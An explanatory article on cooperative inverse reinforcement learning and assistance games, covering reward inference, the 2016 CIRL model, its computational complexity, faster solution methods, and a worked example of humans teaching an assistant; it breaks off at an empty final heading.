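# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

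## Learning what someone wants from what they do

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards what the person wants, when only the person knows what that is. Both receive the same reward. The machine starts out uncertain about that reward and learns about it from the person's behaviour, and the person can behave in ways that make the learning easier. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers at first called it by that title, or CIRL for short.

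Such a model is useful because people are bad at stating objectives. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The reward seems sensible, but the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. A designer can instead have the machine estimate the reward from evidence, and people's behavior is an obvious source.

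### Rewards, policies and hidden goals

In a simple example, a person is cooking breakfast in a kitchen with a household robot that can fetch things. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including what is on the counter, whether the stove is on, and where the person and the robot are standing. An *action* is a move available in that state, such as opening the fridge. Actions change the state, and the result sometimes depends on chance, since the milk may have run out. A *reward* is a number for each step that measures how good the step was for the person, such as +10 when breakfast reaches the table and −1 for every minute of work. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

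Most models also give less weight to later rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a breakfast worth 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the kitchen reached that state. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that a machine uses to find a good policy from the rewards it receives.

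The robot in the kitchen can see the counter, but not what the person has in mind. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers cases like this, where the agent that has to act sees only part of the state. In place of the missing part it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each thing the truth might be. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, designed an assistant around a simple POMDP of this kind. The assistant sees the whole world except for the person's goal, and the goal stays the same until the task ends. Each time the person acts, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

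new P(goal) = old P(goal) × P(action | state, goal) / Z

Here P(action | state, goal) is the probability that a person with that goal would take that action in that state, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the person wants either pancakes or an omelette, and the robot initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The person reaches for the flour. Someone making pancakes would do this with probability 0.6, and someone making an omelette with probability 0.1, perhaps to move the bag out of the way. Multiplying each by the prior gives 0.30 and 0.05. Dividing these by their sum, 0.35, gives probabilities of 0.86 for pancakes and 0.14 for an omelette. If the person then takes the milk, which pancake makers do twice as often as omelette makers, the probability of pancakes rises to 0.92. Taking eggs would not change the probability, because both dishes need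 them.

The robot uses its belief about the person's goal to choose how to help. In one shortcut, Fern and colleagues calculate the value of each possible act of help under every goal, then average those values, weighted by the belief. Suppose that fetching the maple syrup saves the person two minutes if they are making pancakes and loses them three minutes to clutter if they are not. At even odds the expected gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3, a loss of half a minute, so the robot does better to stay put. Once the flour is out, pancakes are more likely, and the same calculation gives a gain of about 1.3 minutes. The shortcut values every action as if the robot will know the goal after one step, so it assigns no value to asking a question, which is useful only for its answer. A full solution of the POMDP does include that value, but it takes much more computation. When the team added some look-ahead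 search to their assistant, it helped slightly and took a lot of computing time.

### From behaviour back to reward

The kitchen robot had two possible goals and a known probability for every action under each. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the more general problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from a reward to a policy. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. In the most basic version, an observer who knows how the environment works watches someone act optimally in it and looks for the reward function that makes the behaviour optimal.

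Any observed behaviour is always consistent with many reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three causes. First, a reward that is the same for every action in every state makes all behaviour optimal, so a cook who cared about nothing might still make pancakes. Second, doubling every reward changes no decision. Third, the observed behaviour may not distinguish between two rewards that differ in substance. For example, a person who makes pancakes every morning in a well-stocked kitchen may like either omelettes or porridge next best, and watching more of these mornings will never show which.

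Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the estimate is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the ambiguity can remain even with infinite data, but that it does no harm when all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome. The doubled reward is therefore harmless, and so is the open question about omelettes and porridge as long as there is flour. Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by choosing the reward under which the observed policy is most clearly better than the alternatives, which gives a single answer but doesn't guarantee that it is right. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir instead introduced an algorithm that returns a probability distribution over reward functions, which is the same kind of belief the kitchen robot has.

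People also make mistakes, and an observer who assumes perfect behaviour will rule out the true reward at the first slip. The usual remedy is to assume that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*: better options are likelier, but any option can occur. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give for a choice c from a set of options, the probability is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

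where r is the reward function, the sum runs over every option c′ in the set, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person takes the better one half the time if β = 0, about 73% of the time if β = 1, and about 95% of the time if β = 3. As β grows without limit the person never errs. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by asking for the most random pattern of choice that still comes, on average, within a fixed margin of the best reward. A wider margin means a lower β. Fern and colleagues used a formula of the same shape to give their assistant a starting estimate of how a person would act, which it then adjusted to the individual user.

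AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard models of how behaviour relates to reward: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and causal entropy maximisation, under which a person gives up some reward for variety in their actions. All three amount to treating people as optimal apart from some noise, which is a convenient assumption more than a finding about people. Real behaviour is far more complicated, so an observer who relies on any of these models will have the wrong model in most situations.

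Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants, also uses the Boltzmann formula. People choose which of two samples of machine behaviour they prefer, such as two answers to one question. An algorithm then fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula with two options. If the reward model scores the answers at 2 and 1, and β is 1, it predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn high scores from the fitted reward model. OpenAI and DeepMind tried the method in 2017 on Atari games and simple robot tasks such as backflips, where the human's only job was to make these comparisons.

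### Two players with one payoff

So far the person has been a source of data. Once the person and the machine can each react to the other, they are in a game in the technical sense, where what each player gets depends on what both of them do. In a *common-payoff game*, all players get the same payoff. This differs from the principal–agent problems of economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has their own interests. As Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a robot has no such interests. For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the whole difficulty is that the robot doesn't know the right reward, since anyone who could write that reward down could program it in.

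Players who share a payoff can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two cooks are shopping for one breakfast in separate aisles and cannot talk. Each gets 10 if both buy ingredients for pancakes, 6 if both buy for an omelette, and nothing if they buy for different dishes. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most while the other player's policy stays fixed, so if one cook is buying for an omelette, the other's best response is to do the same. An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. Both cooks buying for an omelette is an equilibrium because neither can gain by switching alone, even though both would be better off with pancakes.

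Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from the simplest plan for using IRL, in which a robot watches a person, infers the person's reward function and then acts on it. They found two problems with this plan. The first is that the robot would take on the person's desires as its own. For example, a robot can use IRL to learn that people often want coffee in the morning, but it should not want coffee itself. This problem is easy to fix. The robot's objective is always to maximise reward for the human, and what it learns changes only its estimate of what that reward is.

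The plan also assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if alone, but efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. A person who makes one cup of coffee as fast as possible while the robot watches leaves out most of what the robot will need to know. A person who meant to teach would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and say what to do about a pot left too long on the heating plate. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or make a trial cup that nobody can drink. Standard IRL doesn't model any of this. It treats every observed action as an efficient step towards what the person wants, so a detour to point out the spare coffee would count as evidence that the person likes going to that cupboard. Changing the inference alone won't fix this, because the person now acts partly so that the robot will learn. The model also has to represent the person as choosing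 actions with the robot in mind.

### From hidden goals to assistance games

Formal models of helping predate the 2016 paper. Fern and colleagues published a first version of theirs in 2007 and a longer paper under the same title in 2014. The intended users included knowledge workers and people with dementia. They called the later form of the model a hidden-goal MDP. In it, the person and the assistant take turns, the assistant may always choose to do nothing, and all rewards count from the person's point of view. The team tested the model on people playing two game-like computer tasks and on people finding the right folder on a desktop computer. The assistant substantially reduced the users' effort in all three settings.

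They also proved that choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete even when the result of every action is certain, so no fast general method is known. The proof relies on an unusual person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the task is over. The goals of most people cooking or using a computer are easier to infer, which is why the shortcuts worked as well as they did.

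In the hidden-goal model, the person is part of the environment. A fixed rule, which need not be a good one, gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. The assistant can learn this rule, but the person cannot choose to act differently because an assistant is watching, so they cannot teach it. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell made the human a second player, who picks a policy to maximise the common reward and can give up some reward now if the robot will help better later. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's group with introducing assistance games independently, but the 2016 paper cites Fern's model and treats it as a special case of its own in which the hidden parameter represents a goal state.

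Russell introduced the idea to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposed three principles for the design of AI. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he presents assistance games as the precise form of these principles and says they were originally called CIRL. He also argues that uncertainty about the objective changes how a machine should act when more evidence may arrive, because the machine then has a reason to wait for that evidence or seek it. He grants that if nothing will ever resolve the uncertainty, the machine can average over the possible objectives and pursue the average.

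The newer name, "assistance games", has since spread, along with a more general description of the players. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) describes an informed agent and an uninformed one who interact repeatedly and share a reward function. The informed agent, the human, observes a hidden state of the world, while the assistant observes only what the human does.

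## The rules of the game, who knows what, and how it is solved

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistance game as a Markov game with two players and identical payoffs. The world moves from state to state as in an MDP, except that a human, H, and an assistant, R, both act at every step. The definition has eight parts:

- S, the set of world states. A world state does not include what the human wants.
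- A_H, the set of actions open to the human.
- A_R, the set of actions open to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players take actions a_H and a_R in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, stays the same for the whole game.
- r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive for a step.
- P₀(s, θ), the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter.
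- γ, the discount factor.

A reward parameter can be as simple as the name of a dish, or it can be a list of weights for how much the person cares about things like speed, tidiness and taste.

### One round in the kitchen

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with a cooking task. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human wants, and 0 otherwise. The human cannot name the dish, which represents the trouble people have in saying exactly what they want.

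A round goes as follows:

1. Chance draws the starting state and θ from the prior. Suppose the counter is empty and θ is "sandwich". The human sees θ and the assistant does not.
2. Both players look at the counter and choose their actions at the same moment. The human prepares bread and the assistant prepares meat.
3. Each player sees what the other did. Both receive the reward for this step, which is 0 because the dish is unfinished.
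4. The transition probabilities give the next state, a counter with one unit of bread and one of meat. The players go back to step 2.

The sandwich now needs one more unit of bread. If both players add one, there will be three and the dish will be spoiled, so the assistant has to decide whether to add the bread or leave it to the other player.

How much the assistant learns from the first unit of bread depends on the human's policy. Both dishes need bread, so if the human would have started with it in either case, the assistant learns nothing. If the human would have started the soup with tomatoes, the assistant can be certain that the dish is a sandwich. The same action can therefore change the assistant's belief a lot or not at all, depending on what the human would have done under every other value of θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call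 this a distinctive feature of assistance games.

### Who knows what

| | Human | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| World state at each step | Sees it | Sees it |
| Past actions of both players | Sees them | Sees them |
| Reward parameter θ | Sees it at the start | Never sees it |
| Reward received at each step | Can work it out from θ | Never sees it |
| Prior, transition probabilities, reward formula, discount factor | Knows them | Knows them |

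The assistant receives a reward that it never observes. In the formal definition, the assistant's policy chooses an action using only the history of states and actions, while the human's policy also takes θ as an input. If the assistant could observe its reward after each step, it could learn by trial and error, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and would have much less need to pay attention to the human.

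Some later versions relax this rule. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, θ can change from round to round, and the assistant sees the reward after it acts. Because it still doesn't see θ, it cannot tell what a different action would have earned.

The assistant knows the reward formula. It knows exactly how good every outcome would be for someone who wants soup, and is unsure only whether this human wants soup. This also means that the assistant can never assign any probability to a wish missing from Θ, whatever the human does.

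The prior and the rules are common knowledge, meaning both players know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. Since the history is also public, a human who knows how the assistant interprets actions can follow its belief from step to step and plan to change it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for either.

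### Moving at the same time or in turn

In the 2016 definition, the players move simultaneously, so the human's action can influence the assistant only from the next step onwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human go first, so the assistant sees the human's action, updates its belief and then acts in the same step. The order matters most in short games. Suppose a game lasts one step, two dishes are equally likely, and the assistant must pick the one ingredient that suits the dish. If the players move simultaneously, the assistant will be right half the time whatever the human does, but if it moves second, it can be right every time, as long as the human acts differently for each dish.

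Turn-taking fits inside the original definition, because the state can include whose turn it is and the rules can give the other player's action no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to model apprenticeship as a learning phase followed by a phase in which the assistant works alone.

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant commits to a whole policy at the start of each episode and announces it, and the human then responds. In one example, the human walks through a maze towards a target while the assistant, which doesn't know where the target is, decides which doors to unlock. The assistant never observes the reward, but the human's path may reveal more about the target in some layouts than in others, so the assistant can choose the doors partly for what it will learn.

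### Games in which interests conflict

Economists have long studied games in which one player knows something that another does not. In a signalling game, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) define it in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, chance draws a "type" that only the sender sees. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees it and chooses an action. In equilibrium, the receiver's action is best given its belief about the type, the sender's message is best given how the receiver will respond, and the belief follows by Bayes' rule from the sender's strategy whenever some type would send the message.

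An assistance game looks much like a signalling game in which θ is the type and the human's action is the message. The main difference is that the sender and receiver in a signalling game each have their own payoffs. A job applicant may want to look more able than they are, and an employer who knows this will discount what the applicant says. In an assistance game the receiver maximises the sender's utility, so the human gains nothing by misleading an assistant that interprets the message correctly. Benavoli and colleagues, who use a version of the signalling game to analyse when a machine should defer to a human, call this the key difference.

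The messages also differ from those in the simplest signalling games, where they don't directly affect the payoffs. In an assistance game, the human communicates through actions that also help or hinder the task. By preparing tomatoes, the human tells the assistant about the soup and also puts tomatoes on the counter. The action that communicates best may be a poor one for the task, so the players have to weigh communication against progress on the task.

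Interests also conflict in the principal–agent models of economics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975), which describes many cases of misaligned incentives. An employee who understood perfectly what the employer wants might still prefer to do something else, whereas the two players of an assistance game could coordinate fully once the assistant learned θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that the game then becomes an ordinary MDP in which a single decision-maker chooses both actions.

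The model assumes that the assistant's only objective is the human's reward, so the two have no conflict of interest. It does not address how an engineer would build such an assistant.

### Why two planners are harder than one

Solving the game, in the 2016 paper's sense, means finding an optimal policy pair, the pair with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards under the prior. This is difficult because the players have to act on different information. A problem in which several agents share a reward but each sees only its own observations is called a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. An example is two robots pushing a box together without time to stop and talk.

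*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, first presented in 2000) establishes how hard such problems are over a fixed number of steps. Computers can solve an MDP in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, as is solving the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem, and any algorithm that solves one will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

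A small example shows where the double exponential comes from. Suppose each player gets one of two possible observations at each of ten steps. A policy must give an action for every history of observations, and there are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 such histories. With two actions to choose from, each player has 2^2046 possible policies, a number with 616 digits.

Bernstein and colleagues proved the result with a puzzle about tiles. The environment picks two positions on a large grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position without knowing the other agent's position. The tiles must match if the positions are the same, and fit together if the positions are adjacent. The agents lose a point if they break a rule. They can be sure of losing nothing only if they agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid, and the grid can be exponentially larger than the description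 of the problem.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. A single agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief about the hidden state. Two agents with different observations have different beliefs, and each must also consider what the other might have seen. If a communication channel makes all observations public, the problem reduces to one with a single planner.

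In an assistance game, the human privately learns θ before the first move. Everything else is public, so the assistant has no private information.

### The imagined coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a method from control theory, described in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012). The method imagines a coordinator that sees only the information that all the players share. Because the coordinator lacks their private information, it gives each player a *prescription*, a rule that turns whatever the player privately knows into an action.

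Their smallest example has two players. Both see a common signal, each also sees a private signal, and each then picks one of two actions. Each signal has two possible values. A player's strategy must cover four combinations of signals, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees the common signal first, so it only has to choose a rule for how each player responds to their private signal. Each player has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. Comparing these pairs for each value of the common signal takes 32 evaluations instead of 256 and gives the same answer.

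When the game lasts many steps, the coordinator issues new prescriptions at each step and keeps a belief about everything it cannot see. This makes its task a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy in the original problem has a counterpart for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The players don't need an actual coordinator, because its calculation uses only information they share. Each player can do that calculation and apply its own prescription.

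In an assistance game, the coordinator sees the world state and both players' actions, so only θ is hidden from it. It prescribes a rule for the human that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". It prescribes just an action for the assistant, because the assistant has no private information that a rule could depend on.

According to Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, every assistance game has a corresponding POMDP with one decision-maker and |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For every policy pair in the game, this POMDP has a policy that earns the same sum of discounted rewards. For example, a kitchen with 1,000 world states and 10 possible dishes gives 10,000 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private history, which can grow at every step.

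It follows (Corollary 1) that there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current world state and its belief about θ, and the human's depend only on those and θ itself. Neither player needs to remember how the assistant came to that belief. On two mornings with different histories, the players can act the same way if θ is the same, the counter looks the same and the assistant gives each dish the same probability.

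When the human follows a prescription exactly, the assistant updates its belief by ruling out every θ for which the prescription would have given a different action, then rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if there are ten equally likely dishes and the prescription assigns bread to three of them, each of those three has probability one third after the assistant sees the human choose bread. If the human has four possible actions, the prescription can divide the ten dishes into at most four groups, so one action cannot always identify the dish.

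### The choices that remain

The coordinator has few hidden states to track but many prescriptions to choose from. Each prescription pairs a rule for the human with an action for the assistant. The rule assigns one of |A_H| actions to each of |Θ| reward parameters, so there are |A_H| to the power |Θ| possible rules, and each can be paired with any of the assistant's |A_R| actions. With 10 possible goals and 4 actions per player, the coordinator has 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, choices at every step. With 20 goals it has about 4.4 trillion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem has a much larger set of actions and may still be very challenging.

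Malik and colleagues avoid going through the rules by changing the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a plan from the values of the plans that can follow it. A plan σ for the assistant consists of an action a_R to take now and a further plan for each thing the human might do. Exact POMDP methods start at the last step, where plans are easy to value, and work backwards.

One obstacle is that a POMDP needs a fixed probability for everything the environment does, including what the human does. But a human who thinks about the assistant will behave differently depending on what the assistant is going to do. Malik and colleagues noticed that working backwards solves this. By the time the algorithm values plan σ, it has already valued all of σ's continuations. The human knows θ, and so knows the full state s, which is the world state together with θ. The value of each human action is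 therefore

Q(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V(s′, σ after a_H)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and "σ after a_H" is the plan with which σ responds to that action. A rational human picks the action with the highest value, so the value of the plan is

V(s, σ) = r(s) + γ · max Q(s, a_H, σ)

with the maximum over the human's actions.

Suppose the assistant plans to set the table now, then fetch syrup if the person takes flour and ham if the person takes cheese. For someone who wants pancakes, taking flour is worth 10 and taking cheese is worth 4. For someone who wants an omelette, flour is worth 1 and cheese 9. Leaving aside immediate rewards and discounting, the plan is worth the higher value in each case, which is 10 if θ is "pancakes" and 9 if θ is "omelette". An assistant that thinks the two equally likely values the plan at 9.5. Another plan, fetching syrup straight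 away whatever the person takes, might be worth 11 for pancakes and 5 for an omelette. It averages 8 at even odds, but if the assistant is 90% sure of pancakes, it is worth 10.4, compared with 9.9 for the first plan.

The algorithm found the human's best action for pancakes without considering what the human would do for an omelette. This works because σ already fixes the assistant's response to every action, so the choice made under one θ does not affect the value under another. The assistant uses its belief only at the end, to average the values and pick a plan. With ten goals and four human actions, the update makes 40 evaluations for each world state and plan, whereas the coordinator had to consider 4¹⁰ rules, about a million. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each step of the calculation needs less time and memory by a factor of |A_H| to the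 power |Θ|.

The same change makes room for people who make mistakes. In place of the maximum, the update can use an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one:

V(s, σ) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(a_H | Q) · Q(s, a_H, σ)

For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.5, the first plan above is worth about 9.7 for pancakes and 8.9 for an omelette, because the person sometimes reaches for the wrong thing. If the two dishes are equally likely, the plan is worth 9.3 instead of 9.5. Malik and colleagues require only that the probability of each action depends on the Q-values, which take account of what the assistant will do later. The method therefore covers people who think ahead about the assistant but sometimes make mistakes, though not people whose mistakes are unrelated to the value of their options. The designer also has to supply the formula for the mistakes.

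### What the faster method could solve in 2018

Malik and colleagues tested the update on the cooking task. With two ingredients, the times to find the optimal policy were:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

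The largest measured speed-up was about 3,500 times, at three recipes. From four recipes on, the standard method used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours.

The structure of the plans helps explain why adding ingredients requires so much more computation. Each ingredient gives the human one more action, and the assistant's plan needs a separate branch for every human action. With four actions per player, there are 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 possible plans for two steps and about 4.4 trillion for three, before the algorithm discards any. The modified update stops computation from growing exponentially with the number of goals, but it doesn't prevent this growth in the number of plans.

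For larger problems, the team added the update to two approximate POMDP algorithms. The first, point-based value iteration, evaluates plans only at a sample of beliefs. With five ingredients and an hour to run, its standard form found a policy with a value of zero, while the modified form reached the highest possible value with five, six and seven ingredients. The second, POMCP, estimates values by simulating many possible games. With four ingredients and four recipes, it scored an average of 0.43 after 30,000 simulations in its standard form and 0.63 with the update, though results varied widely between runs.

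The team also tried a game in which a scientist and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover around a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, and only the scientist knows which rocks are valuable. When each could take two steps per turn, standard POMCP ran out of memory, but the modified version found the optimal policy within two hours. The largest problem the team solved, one of the cooking tasks, had about 10 billion states.

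These were large numbers for the field in 2018, but the tasks were still toy problems, which Malik and colleagues said were far from the high-dimensional, continuous real world. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac wrote in 2026 that even with the exponential saving, planning over beliefs remains too slow for an assistant to do while it is running. Researchers have since turned to neural networks for bigger games, but these don't guarantee an optimal policy.

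Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which each round consists of one human action and one response. Even in a game this short, ten goals and four actions per player allow 4¹⁰ × 4⁴ policy pairs, about 268 million. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward over many rounds, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. This limit applies even if one planner chooses both policies. They also give an efficient algorithm that reaches the limit.

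### The agreement the solution takes for granted

An optimal policy pair is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. The coordinator makes this possible by giving both players their prescriptions. An actual person receives no prescription, and so may follow a different optimal pair from the assistant. Suppose that a person can press a red or a blue button before breakfast. In one optimal pair, red means pancakes and blue means an omelette. In another, the meanings are reversed. Both pairs earn the full reward, but if the person follows the first and the assistant follows the second, every breakfast will be wrong.

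The method of Malik and colleagues has the same gap. It values each of the assistant's plans by assuming that the human knows the plan and responds to it, perfectly or with some noise, but it doesn't specify how the human would learn the plan. Having each player keep improving its policy in response to the other's isn't enough either. Nayyar and colleagues point out that this process can stop at an equilibrium that is not the best pair of policies, as with the two cooks who both shop for an omelette.

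Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing an optimal policy pair from solving the game, because a working assistant would have to deal with a partner whose policy it doesn't know. Their reduction assumes that someone can program both players to follow one coordinated policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the optimal pair could still help train people to be better teachers, and they leave to future work how two independent players come to respond well to each other.

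## Why the human teaches, and how the two settle on a convention

The rules of an assistance game don't require the human to teach. Teaching is worthwhile only when it brings the two players more reward than working directly on the task, and that depends on how the assistant will respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work this out in an example about office supplies that is small enough to solve by hand.

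### Paperclips and staples

The human moves first and makes two items: two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends. The reward parameter θ is a number between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples bring both players a reward of

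θ · p + (1 − θ) · q

At the start, the assistant considers every value of θ equally likely. The human's two items are worth at most 2, while the assistant's can be worth 90, so her move matters mainly because the assistant can learn about θ from it.

The assistant moves last and will learn nothing more before the game ends. According to Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper, an assistant in this position does best to act as if θ equaled the mean of its belief. This holds here because the reward is linear in θ, so the expected reward for any batch of supplies depends only on the mean.

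Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. An assistant that knows this policy and sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At that mean, making 90 staples is worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 paperclips is worth 15, so the assistant makes staples. In general, 90 staples are best when the mean is below 4/9, 90 paperclips are best when it is above 5/9, and 50 of each are best in between.

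Acting on the mean makes the best use of a vague belief, but a more precise belief would be better. An assistant that knows nothing about θ has a mean belief of 0.5, so it makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples. That batch is worth 50 to every human, but one who has no use for paperclips would have valued 90 staples at 90.

### When a small sacrifice pays

In an expert demonstration, the human maximises her own immediate reward and ignores what the assistant learns from her behaviour. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three options are equally good.

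The assistant's best response to an expert is to use IRL. After seeing two staples, it believes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. After two paperclips it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. If she acts as an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9, and the total is 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1 from her own move, but the assistant makes 50 of each and the total is 51. By giving up 0.02 on her own move, she gains 4.1 from the assistant's.

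The same comparison shows when she should make one of each. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. These values are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. For a human who leans towards paperclips, making two paperclips is worth 92θ, which equals 51 when θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response is to make one of each whenever θ is in [41/92, 51/92].

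The assistant has no reason to change its policy. When it sees one of each, its belief now covers the whole interval instead of the single value 0.5, but the mean is still 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. When it sees two staples, the mean is about 0.22, so it still makes staples. The two policies are best responses to each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this equilibrium is the optimal one.

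The average total reward over all values of θ shows how much the teaching is worth:

| How the two play | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| The assistant ignores the human's move | 51.50 |
| The human gives expert demonstrations | 69.00 |
| The human teaches | 69.27 |
| The assistant knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Most of the benefit comes from the assistant paying attention to the human at all. Teaching adds only 0.27 because it changes what the human does in 11% of cases. In those cases it adds 2.5 on average, and nearly 5 when θ is close to 0.5. It also eliminates about 98% of the shortfall that expert demonstrations leave.

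### What this means for systems that learn from demonstrations

Theorem 3 generalises the point: in some games, a human who faces an assistant designed for expert demonstrations does best by not giving them. This does not hold for every game. If θ could only be 0.1 or 0.9 in the office example, the assistant could learn everything it needs from an expert demonstration.

The theorem poses a problem for designers because many methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator is an expert. The better a user understands such a system, the more reason she has to violate that assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the system learn quickly, even if those demonstrations earn somewhat less reward. They add that wrong assumptions about users notoriously expose software bugs, citing an investigation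 of accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

In an interview on a podcast about AI risk research (Filan, 2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, extended the point to language. He said that describing a goal in words makes sense only if the speaker expects the words to change what the machine does later. A system that applied standard IRL to someone's speech would learn how they want it to talk.

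### Teaching on a grid

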